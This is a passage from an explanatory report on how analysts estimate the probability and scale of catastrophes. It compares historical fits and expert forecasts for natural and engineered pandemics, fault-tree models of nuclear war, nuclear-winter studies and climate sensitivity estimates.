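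They also estimated that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about every 59 years. But governments restricted contact between people during COVID-19, and modelling suggested that some countries might otherwise have had up to eight times as many deaths. An epidemic of that higher intensity would occur every 209 years, and someone who lived for 100 years would have a 38 per cent chance of seeing one.

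Marani and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 332 to 489 years for the 400-year figure. This is too narrow, because it allows for errors of up to 50 per cent in the historical data but not for doubt about the shape of the curve or the future rate of epidemics. In a conference abstract from earlier in 2021, they extrapolated the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should happen at least once every 12,000 years. Killing that many people within a single year would take almost 90 times the intensity of 1918, the most intense event in their data, and no record can show whether the power law still holds at that level.

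### Why similar evidence led to different conclusions

The values of ξ in the two fits differ by less than half of Cirillo and Taleb's standard error, so the disagreement isn't about how heavy the tail is.

Some of the difference comes from what each team measured. HIV/AIDS is the fourth-largest epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list, with about 30 million deaths over a century, but its intensity was low. Marani and colleagues left it out because it is ongoing. They also left out the Black Death, which came before 1600. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, it killed about 16 people per thousand each year for 22 years, nearly three times the intensity of the 1918 flu.

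The rest of the difference comes from how each team thought such a fit should be used. Cirillo and Taleb took the heavy tail as a reason to distrust point estimates and prepare for the worst. Marani and colleagues produced point estimates for people who plan health spending. A planner can accept both the heavy tail and a 400-year interval, because the tail describes the size of pandemics and the interval describes their frequency.

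Cirillo and Taleb are right that the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to preparation, but their rejection of epidemiological models goes further than their evidence supports. Although some models forecast COVID-19 badly, governments still have to decide during an outbreak whether to close schools, and a tail index doesn't show whether that would slow a particular virus. Justifying an expensive precaution also requires some estimate of how much it would help, which past death tolls can't provide.

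### Missing outbreaks and changed conditions

Chroniclers rarely recorded small epidemics in the distant past. Only 11 of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list began before 1400, although those years make up three-quarters of the period it covers, and the 11 include the two largest. Early Chinese records are also sparse. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* (2025) counted 5,338 epidemic records over 2,500 years, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368. Better record-keeping may explain part of the later increase, according to the study.

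Epidemics that killed a few thousand people don't affect a fit that starts at 200,000 deaths. But if chroniclers missed epidemics that killed half a million, the ones they recorded are unusually large, and the tail of the distribution looks heavier than it is. Leaving out epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did in their test, doesn't reproduce this bias, because small epidemics are more likely to be missing than large ones.

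Even a complete record of past pandemics would describe a world different from today's. *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* (Manheim, 2018) argues that the probability of a very large natural pandemic is more uncertain than the historical record or earlier analyses suggest. It questions a common assumption that the worst natural pandemics are less likely than the worst artificial ones and so deserve less attention. As Beard and colleagues describe the argument, selection biases make it unclear how past patterns relate to present risk. Modern travel and larger cities help diseases spread, but antibiotics and vaccines would have stopped many of the old epidemics.

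Researchers disagree about whether epidemics are becoming more common. Marani and colleagues relied on evidence that new diseases emerged more often between 1940 and 2000. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) called the World Health Organization's similar claim about epidemics "poorly founded". This matters because tripling the rate of new epidemics roughly triples the chance of an extreme one.

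Simulation is one way to take present conditions into account. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report, describes how modellers estimate how often a pandemic might start and how far it might spread, then simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. *Pandemic risk*, an earlier study of expected losses, cites a model built for insurers that puts the yearly chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5 and 1 per cent, or one every 100 to 200 years. That is two to four times as often as Marani and colleagues estimated. Modellers can change the assumptions about travel or medicine one at a time, but they still need the historical record to decide how severe the worst simulated diseases should be.

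### What engineered pathogens do to the fit

All these fits assume that the next pandemic will come from the same process as the earlier ones. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible would come from a new process, with its own frequency and distribution of sizes. The total risk is the sum of the risks from both processes, and data on natural epidemics provide information about only the natural one.

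Suppose natural epidemics kill more than a billion people once every 2,000 years on average, and a new technology adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that does the same. The total risk is then three times the estimate from the historical record. But there would still be a 97 per cent chance of no such attack in 30 years, so getting through those years without one would be hardly any evidence against the danger.

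The economist Matt Clancy uses the term "time of perils" for a future period in which advances in biology suddenly raise the risk from biological weapons. For most of history, very few people could have made a weapon capable of causing a pandemic. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites research that found the main barrier was laboratory skill, more than access to materials. If that barrier falls, perhaps because AI systems help novices, the rate of attacks could change faster than any record of past attacks could show.

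### The dispute over laboratory-made influenza

A laboratory accident could also start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make certain viruses, including influenza, more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and offered a simple model of the risk, which multiplies the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control.

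High-containment laboratories in the United States had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2 per cent a year. Estimates of the chance that an infection would lead to uncontrolled spread ranged from 5 to 60 per cent. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied these figures to get a chance of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a year of such work. They called this an illustration and listed reasons why it might be too high or too low.

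Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did this kind of research, used the same two factors in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). His result was between 2.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per person per year. Ten people had access to his laboratory, so the figure for the whole laboratory is ten times as high. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is still about 40 million times larger than the laboratory figure. The table breaks down this gap.

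| Fouchier's input | Reduces the estimate by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses; there were none, so he uses "fewer than one" instead of four | 4 | US reports |
| Ten people per laboratory instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | US reports and his own laboratory |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Studies of vaccines in the general population |
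| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | 100 | Assumption based on studies of treated people |
| Quarantine after exposure | 100 | Assumption that contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| Strains spread less well in people | 2 | Assumption based on animal experiments |

The infection rate accounts for a factor of about 2,000 in the gap, and the chance of spread for a factor of 20,000. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two factors of 100 make up more than half of the gap, and together with the factor of 10 for equipment and training, these round numbers make up about two-thirds. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for how well each safety measure works, but considered his assumptions conservative.

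Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 arbitrary in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. They thought that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker at most five to eight times less infectious, even if everything went well. They also accused Fouchier of double counting, because many workers in the original infection statistics already had vaccines and drugs.

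The US reports recorded no virus infections, but this was weak evidence too. By the rule of three, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years gives an upper limit of about 0.15 per cent per laboratory per year, only slightly below the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. Viruses had also infected workers at high-containment laboratories in other countries.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection is that drugs and quarantine both help only if someone notices the exposure. Fouchier's factors for these two measures multiply to a 500-fold reduction in risk. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the true reduction is only about tenfold, because the unnoticed cases keep their full risk. They quoted a review which found that most laboratory infections had no identifiable direct cause. They also pointed to three recent accidents in which staff moved dangerous material out of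 high containment because they believed it was safe, so the original laboratory's precautions no longer applied.

Fouchier reasonably argued that an average over many laboratories may overstate the risk in a very careful one. But his final figure is so low that the chance of an error in his argument matters more than the figure. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is right and Fouchier's is wrong would put the risk at no less than one in ten million per laboratory per year, which is 40,000 times Fouchier's lowest estimate for his laboratory.

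Fouchier also argued that nature is the greater danger, since influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century. Matching that rate would take 33 laboratories doing such work by Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate of the risk, and about a billion by Fouchier's estimate.

In a more detailed assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research of this type at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) doubled this estimate to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries, which gave 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. The upper figure is still fifty times the lower one, and most such pandemics would fall far short of a global catastrophe.

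### Estimates for natural and engineered pandemics

The available figures for deliberate attacks are judgements, because there is no accident rate to start from. Clancy considers the best to be those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) debated catastrophic risks and revised their estimates. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) collects older figures from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference and from the philosopher Toby Ord.

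| Estimate | Event | Natural | Engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Kills over 1% of people within five years, by 2100 | 3.6% | 4% |
| XPT specialists | Same | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Oxford survey | Kills over a billion people by 2100 | 5% | 10% |
| Oxford survey | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.05% | 2% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.01% | 3% |

The forecasters thought natural and engineered pandemics were almost equally likely at the lowest threshold. The estimated engineered risk was twice the natural risk at a billion deaths, 40 times at extinction, and 300 times for Ord's existential catastrophe. The comparison is rough because the groups differ, but it suggests that people expect historical data to matter less as the threshold rises.

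The XPT specialists also expected the annual engineered risk to peak between 2030 and 2050, a pattern that a curve fitted to past epidemics can't produce. They put the cumulative risk at 1.2 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 10.3 per cent by 2100, or about 0.34 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.05 per cent a year afterwards.

Even for natural pandemics, the forecasters' estimates differed from the historical fits. An epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 would kill 1 per cent of humanity in under two years. Marani and colleagues estimate that one comes every 400 years, which implies about an 18 per cent chance of at least one between 2022 and 2100. That is more than twice the specialists' figure and about five times the superforecasters'. Modern medicine might justify the lower figures, but the fits can't be used to work out how much lower the chance should be, because Marani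 and colleagues deliberately left out the epidemics that medicine had ended.

More recent work hasn't replaced these judgements with data. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, still cites Ord's estimates, which he meant only to show the right order of magnitude.

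## Can the probability of nuclear war be built up from a chain of events?

Unlike epidemics, nuclear war has no record of smaller cases. Analysts can instead treat it as the last step in a chain of events, use records for the steps that have happened, and estimate the rest.

Martin Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains the method using Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. A tyre then burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had been through this whole sequence before, but Concorde tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of tyres on ordinary airliners, and more than one in ten of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated the probabilities of the other two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks such a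 study might have grounded Concorde before the crash.

For a single chain, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps, as in the estimates for laboratory accidents. Most disasters have more than one possible cause, so the analyst uses a fault tree to combine the chains, multiplying the probabilities of conditions that must all hold at once and adding the yearly rates of branches that could each cause the disaster alone. In a made-up example, two false alarms a year, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of starting a war, contribute 0.1 per cent a year. If border clashes contribute another 0.2 per cent, the total is 0.3 per cent a year, or about a 26 per cent chance of at least one war in a century.

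### Hellman's estimate for another Cuban crisis

In 2008 Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, could find no study of how often nuclear deterrence should be expected to fail, so he made a preliminary estimate. He considered only one route to war, a repeat of the 1962 crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. He later explained each input to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012).

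| Step | Hellman's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Data: three events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | Data: one of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10–50% | Judgement, based on participants' statements |
| That use leads to full-scale nuclear war | 10–50% | Judgement |
| All four steps | 0.02–0.5% a year | Product of the above |

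The three events were the placing of US missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the US plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Hellman had to use judgement to pick them, but the number of events cancels out, because one crisis in 50 years gives the same rate however many events are counted. If he had found six events, the rate of events would have doubled and the share that became crises would have halved. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, object that history could easily have produced one event or five, but this would have changed the result only if the number of crises had changed too.

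The data therefore consist of a single crisis. With one event in 50 years, a standard 95 per cent interval for the annual rate runs from 0.05 to 11 per cent. Hellman used 2 per cent and thought a case could be made for anything from 1 to 4 per cent.

For the third step, Hellman took the top of his range from President Kennedy's guess that the odds of war were between one in three and even. Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy had put them at about 1 per cent, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman set the bottom of the range at 10 per cent because neither adviser knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to go above 1 per cent, but not to choose 10 per cent rather than 3 or 30. The advisers were also unaware of some reassuring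 facts, such as the Kremlin's order to its commander in Cuba not to use any nuclear weapons, although he probably could have.

The fourth step may be unnecessary, since Kennedy could have meant full-scale war. Hellman included it to avoid seeming alarmist, and Beard and colleagues accuse him of openly cherry-picking evidence for that reason. If the low estimate used Bundy's 1 per cent for the third step and the high estimate left out the fourth, the same historical facts would give a range of 0.002 to 1 per cent a year. The high estimate would then be 500 times the low one, instead of 25 times.

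Hellman calls his range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war, but that holds only if his inputs are not too high. In his later chapter he put the risk from all routes at around 1 per cent a year. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022), written after Russia invaded Ukraine, compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that means about 1 per cent and 17 per cent a year. Even the higher figure would take years to refute, because at 17 per cent a year there is still an almost 50 per cent chance of four years without a nuclear war.

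### False alarms between the United States and Russia

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studies a different route, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Its fault tree follows the procedure at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A signal from one type of sensor prompts a conference of operators. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, there is a second conference to assess the threat. If confidence is high, a third conference brings in the president, who may have only minutes to decide.

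From 1977 to 1983 there were 999 conferences at the first stage, six at the second and none at the third. Barrett and colleagues combined these figures with Hellman's work on how often crises occur and with a survey of experts on nuclear terrorism. They gave each uncertain input a range instead of a single value, drew values at random 10,000 times, and calculated the yearly probability of war each time.

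| Yearly probability of inadvertent war | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders might launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |

The upper end of the first interval is 350 times the lower end. Over a century, the lower end means a 2 per cent chance of war and the upper end means near certainty. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values.

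One of the most influential inputs is the chance that a leader would launch, and there is almost no evidence about it. Barrett and colleagues know of only one false alarm that led a US or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, but Russia did not launch. For steps that have never happened, they start from a uniform prior, as in the rule of succession. One alarm without a launch then gives an average launch probability of one in three, which comes mostly from the prior and very little from evidence about how presidents would act.

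The prior also means that lowering the assumed rate of false alarms reduces the calculated risk of war by less than one would expect. Fewer serious alarms in the past mean fewer examples of people handling them safely, which raises the calculated chance that the next one will reach a leader.

Barrett and colleagues compared their result with the 37 years since 1975, in which no such war had happened. That record put an upper limit of 8 per cent on the yearly probability, at 95 per cent confidence. Extending the record to the 50 years from 1976 to 2025 lowers the limit to 5.8 per cent. This rules out only the very top of their interval, just as 80 years without nuclear use rule out only high yearly risks.

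The fault tree is more reliable for comparing safety measures than for estimating the absolute risk, because an error in a shared input, such as the rate of crises, affects both sides of a comparison and partly cancels. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Keeping both countries' forces on lower alert half the time would reduce it to 0.5 per cent.

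Baum and colleagues extended the approach to 14 routes, which they hoped would cover every important way a nuclear war could start. In six, a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis escalates, deliberately or by accident, until a state strikes first. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack, because of a false alarm or because a nuclear weapon has exploded through terrorism, unauthorised action or accident. One would multiply how often each route begins by the chance that it ends in nuclear war, then add up the results.

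"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" includes 60 historical incidents alongside its routes to war. It does not calculate a probability, which is reasonable because most of the inputs would have been guesses. A tree with more routes leaves out fewer dangers than Hellman's single chain, but each new branch adds steps that nobody has observed.

### Fragility or working safeguards?

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to the Common Dreams news report *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). The two counts measure different dangers, because a bomb that explodes by accident is a disaster in itself but starts a war only if a state mistakes it for an attack.

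Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes an example of each. In 1961, a US bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to a declassified report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe. In 1960, US warning systems reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, but officers worked out that the radar had picked up the rising moon.

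Both cases can be read as near misses or as evidence that the safeguards worked. At Goldsboro, preventing an explosion depended on a single switch, but that switch worked. In 1960 the warning system failed badly, but the officers didn't trust it blindly. Researchers who have looked at the whole record disagree in the same way. Baum and colleagues cite one study which argues that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and another which argues that none has since 1945.

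Counting close calls can't settle how likely nuclear war is. There were 21 in 63 years, or one every three years. If each had the same chance of ending in war, the rule of succession would put that chance at 1 in 23 and the yearly risk at 1.4 per cent. The same rule gives 1.5 per cent for 63 years without a war, without counting close calls at all. If there had been twice as many close calls, each would look about half as dangerous, so the count cancels out of the yearly risk, as the number of potential crises does in Hellman's chain.

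It is more informative to know how far each incident went and what stopped it. At NORAD, only six of the 999 first-stage alarms reached the second stage, so the first check worked well. None of the six reached the president, but six cases are too few to show how reliable the second check is. Even if it failed 39 per cent of the time, it would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all six. There is good evidence that the early safeguards work, but very little evidence about the late ones.

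According to Beard and colleagues, Gordon Woo suggests that analysts also use near misses in their estimates, because very rare events are often missing from the record. He calls this method counterfactual analysis.

One method counts each near miss as a fraction of a war. If the Cuban crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, it counts as a third of a war and adds 0.4 percentage points to the average annual probability over 80 years. With Bundy's estimate, it adds only about 0.01 percentage points. The method uses information that a simple count of wars leaves out, but the result still depends on how close each incident came to war, which is disputed.

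Hellman's own estimate shows how little evidence there can be for such fractions. A Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo while US destroyers were trying to force the submarine to the surface, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman suggests a probability of about 25 per cent that the crew would have used it, because one of the two officers wanted to, so his figure is based on two people in one incident. Baum and colleagues add that, according to other accounts, the submarine never came close to launching its nuclear weapons.

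New evidence can make an incident look more dangerous or less. The torpedo story became public only in 2002, forty years after the crisis. Later testimony made an incident in the war of 1973 look less dangerous. Early reports claimed that Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had authorised the assembly of 13 nuclear weapons, but an eyewitness later said that her defence minister had proposed demonstrating Israel's nuclear capability on an unoccupied site and that she had refused.

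### Secrecy, linked steps and opponents who react

Governments hold much of the data these models need. Barrett and colleagues say that NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so they had to assume that the 1977 to 1983 rates still applied. They also assumed that Russia's warning system works roughly like the American one. The incidents that Baum and colleagues collected come disproportionately from the United States, partly because it is more open about its past. If no false alarms were reported from China or Pakistan, that would be poor evidence that none had happened.

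The steps in a chain can also depend on each other. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails one time in a thousand in calm periods and one time in ten during a crisis, and that crises take up 2 per cent of the time. Each safeguard then fails about 0.3 per cent of the time on average. Multiplying the two averages, as if the failures were independent, gives a probability of about 9 in a million that both fail. The true figure is about 200 in a million, more than twenty times higher, because both safeguards are more likely to fail during a crisis.

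Under NORAD's procedures, two types of sensor normally had to agree before operators reported high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, one was enough, and operators could treat the loss of a sensor as a further sign of attack. Barrett and colleagues allow for this difference by giving crises separate branches in their model. On their assumptions, the United States and Russia spend less than 0.2 per cent of the time in a crisis, yet crises account for about half of the risk.

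Dependence also makes close calls harder to count. On 27 October 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without the required permission, another strayed into Soviet airspace, and US destroyers confronted the submarine with the nuclear torpedo. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* traces the dangers of the crisis to incomplete information, inappropriate action by subordinates and mistakes. Each incident could have led to war, but the three can't be counted as independent tests of deterrence because they all arose from the same crisis.

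Fault trees come from engineering, where parts fail without intent, but nuclear war also depends on people, who can choose when to act. Barrett and colleagues assume that a terrorist attack would coincide with a US–Russian crisis only by chance, but they warn that terrorists might wait for a crisis. Opponents can also exploit safety measures. If each side expected the other's submarines to stay far away, one side could move a submarine close and launch a surprise attack. A measure may also lower the risk on one branch of the tree and raise it on another. High alert, for example, is supposed to deter a deliberate attack, but it makes an accidental launch more likely.

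A committee of the US National Academies assessed the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) but did not produce a probability itself. *Reflections*, a chapter in the same study as Hellman's later work, argues that analysts have to combine historical cases, expert judgement, risk assessment and the theory of complex systems, since none is enough alone. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that forecasting has a role in managing escalation, both from conventional to nuclear war and from limited to all-out nuclear war. A forecast for one crisis can use facts about the leaders and forces involved, which a yearly average leaves out.

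Researchers can also ask experts about the whole outcome instead of each step. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent a year. Both figures are within Hellman's range for Cuban crises alone. The mean from Barrett and colleagues, 2 per cent a year, would give a 35 per cent chance of inadvertent war over the same period. A small inadvertent war might kill fewer than 10 million people, but that can explain only part of the gap. The experts evidently thought the danger from false alarms was lower than the fault tree's mean.

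### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The models of Hellman, Barrett and Baum cover only the events leading up to a war. The death toll would depend on the number of weapons, their targets and the weather years later. Burning cities would release soot, which rain soon removes from the lower atmosphere. Soot that rises above about 12 kilometres can stay there for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests far from the war, an effect known as nuclear winter.

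In *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how much food each country would have after different amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere. They assumed that countries would stop trading food. With 5 million tonnes of soot, from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons, about 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year. The figure rose to 2.5 billion with 47 million tonnes, from a larger war between the same countries, and to more than 5 billion with 150 million tonnes, from a war between the United States and Russia.

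Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) questioned whether so much soot would rise so high. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, they simulated the fires as well as the climate, again for 100 small weapons used by India and Pakistan. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than is usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres. The cooling was small, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead started the simulation with 5 million tonnes of soot already in the upper atmosphere, their results were similar to those of earlier studies.

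The two sides therefore agree fairly well about what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about how cities burn. Critics, including Robock, replied that Reisner's team had simulated an area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire simulation too early. Nobody can settle this with a full-scale test. The result also can't be assumed to apply to a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve thousands of larger weapons and many more cities.

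According to a 2023 joint editorial in medical journals, reported in Common Dreams' *Top Medical Journals Publish Unprecedented Joint Call*, such a war could kill 200 million people or more in the near term, and a nuclear winter could kill 5 to 6 billion. A nuclear winter would therefore raise the death toll by a factor of about 25, and the top of Hellman's range for the yearly probability is also 25 times the bottom. The two uncertainties multiply, so the average number of deaths per year ranges from 40,000 (a 0.02 per cent yearly chance of 200 million deaths) to 25 million (a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of 5 billion deaths).

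*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), by another committee of the National Academies, treats the consequences as a chain too, from the use of weapons to fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society. The committee found important gaps in knowledge along the chain and recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios to find where the results diverge. The UN General Assembly has also set up an independent scientific panel of 21 members to study the effects of nuclear war, but not its likelihood, and asked it to report in 2027.

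## How much does physical theory settle about extreme climate change?

Unlike nuclear war, climate change has a tested theory that covers much of the chain from cause to harm. Physicists can measure how much heat carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) traps, and climate models have projected past warming fairly well. Scientists usually sum up the long-term response in one number, the equilibrium climate sensitivity. This is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if atmospheric CO<sub>2</sub> doubled and stayed at that level.

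Each further doubling of CO2 adds roughly the same amount of warming. If the sensitivity is 3 °C, a rise from the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million (ppm) to 560 ppm causes 3 °C of warming, and a rise to 1,120 ppm causes 6 °C. If the sensitivity is 6 °C, the first doubling alone causes 6 °C of warming. The risk of extreme warming therefore depends on future emissions and on how high the sensitivity might be.

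### Why high sensitivities are hard to rule out

Doubling CO<sub>2</sub> would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight, and clouds change too. Suppose these feedbacks add a fraction f of the original warming. The added warming sets off feedbacks of its own, which add f<sup>2</sup>, then f<sup>3</sup>, and so on. The total is

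warming = 1.2 °C × (1 + f + f<sup>2</sup> + …) = 1.2 °C/(1 − f)

Roe and Baker (2007) used this formula in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* to explain why estimates of sensitivity have a long upper tail. Values of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 for f are evenly spaced, but they give 2.4, 3.4 and 6.0 °C of warming. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore makes the uncertainty about the warming lopsided. The table uses one of their examples, in which f follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate models.

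| Feedback, f | Warming from doubled CO<sub>2</sub> | Chance that warming is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.0 °C | 97% |
| 0.50 | 2.4 °C | 88% |
| 0.65 | 3.4 °C | 50% |
| 0.80 | 6.0 °C | 12% |
| 0.90 | 12.0 °C | 3% |

The feedback, f, is as likely to be below 0.4 as above 0.9. A value of 0.4 lowers the middle estimate of warming by 1.4 °C, while 0.9 raises it by 8.6 °C. In the far tail, doubling the level of warming only halves the chance of exceeding it, which is a power law with α = 1. The formula would give an infinite average warming, but it no longer describes a real climate when f is close to 1.

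Roe and Baker argued that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of estimates for climate sensitivity, and they expected the next Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assessment to give a similar range. Hannart and colleagues (2009) replied that, under Roe and Baker's own assumptions, reducing the uncertainty about feedbacks reduces the uncertainty about sensitivity almost in proportion.

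Each side was right about a different part of the distribution. If the mean of f stays at 0.65 and research halves its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8 °C stays at 18 per cent, as Roe and Baker said. But the chance of more than 8 °C falls from 16 to 2 per cent, and the central 66 per cent range shrinks from 2.2–7.5 °C to 2.7–4.7 °C. The lopsided shape has held up better than the pessimism about research. Roe and Armour (2011) found that the observations or the feedbacks would have to change by an implausible amount to make the distribution nearly symmetrical.

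### How the IPCC narrowed the range

The IPCC's "likely" range (at least a 66 per cent chance) was 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007 and 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013, so Roe and Baker's forecast held for one report. The next report halved the width of the range. In its chapter on the subject, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) used four lines of evidence to reach a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a "very likely" (90 per cent) range of 2 to 5 °C.

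| Evidence | Central estimate | Very likely range or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of each feedback | 3.4 °C | 2.1–7.7 °C |
| Measured warming since the 19th century | 2.5–3.5 °C | Above 1.8 °C |
| Climates of the distant past | 3.3–3.4 °C | Above 1.5 °C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3 °C | 1.5–5.0 °C |
| All combined | 3 °C | 2.0–5.0 °C |

An emergent constraint is a pattern across climate models that links something measurable today to a model's sensitivity. If the models that best reproduce recent warming all have moderate sensitivities, that is evidence that the real sensitivity is moderate too.

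Measured warming is a good guide to the lower limit of climate sensitivity but a poor guide to the upper limit, because some parts of the ocean have warmed more slowly than others. As those parts catch up, changes in the clouds above them may add to the warming. Climates of the distant past provide better evidence about the upper limit. The air contained less CO<sub>2</sub> during the last ice age, and if sensitivity were very high, the planet should have been even colder than it was. Sherwood, Webb, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, regarded that cooling as strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C.

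Combining the evidence narrows the range because a value has to fit all of it. Knowledge of the feedbacks alone doesn't exclude 7 °C, but that value is hard to reconcile with evidence from the ice age. This works only if the lines of evidence don't share an error. Forster and colleagues thought it unlikely that all of them were biased together, so they added no extra margin for unknown unknowns to the combined range. They were less sure of its upper end than of the rest, and said they could not rule out values above 5 °C.

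### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

New reconstructions of past climates at first seemed to raise the estimate. The Pliocene, about three million years ago, had roughly as much CO<sub>2</sub> in the air as today. Scientists had thought it was about 3 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, but the new work puts the warming at about 4 °C, which would imply a sensitivity of 4.8 °C.

Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* that this inference is wrong because CO<sub>2</sub> was not the only difference. The Pliocene also had smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and a different arrangement of land and sea. These differences added warmth to the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, which reduced the low clouds there and so warmed the whole planet further. The team ran the Pliocene pattern of ocean temperatures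 through five atmospheric models, and all five were more sensitive to it than to the pattern CO<sub>2</sub> alone would produce. After correcting for this, and for a similar effect in the last ice age, they estimated a median sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 90 per cent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C.
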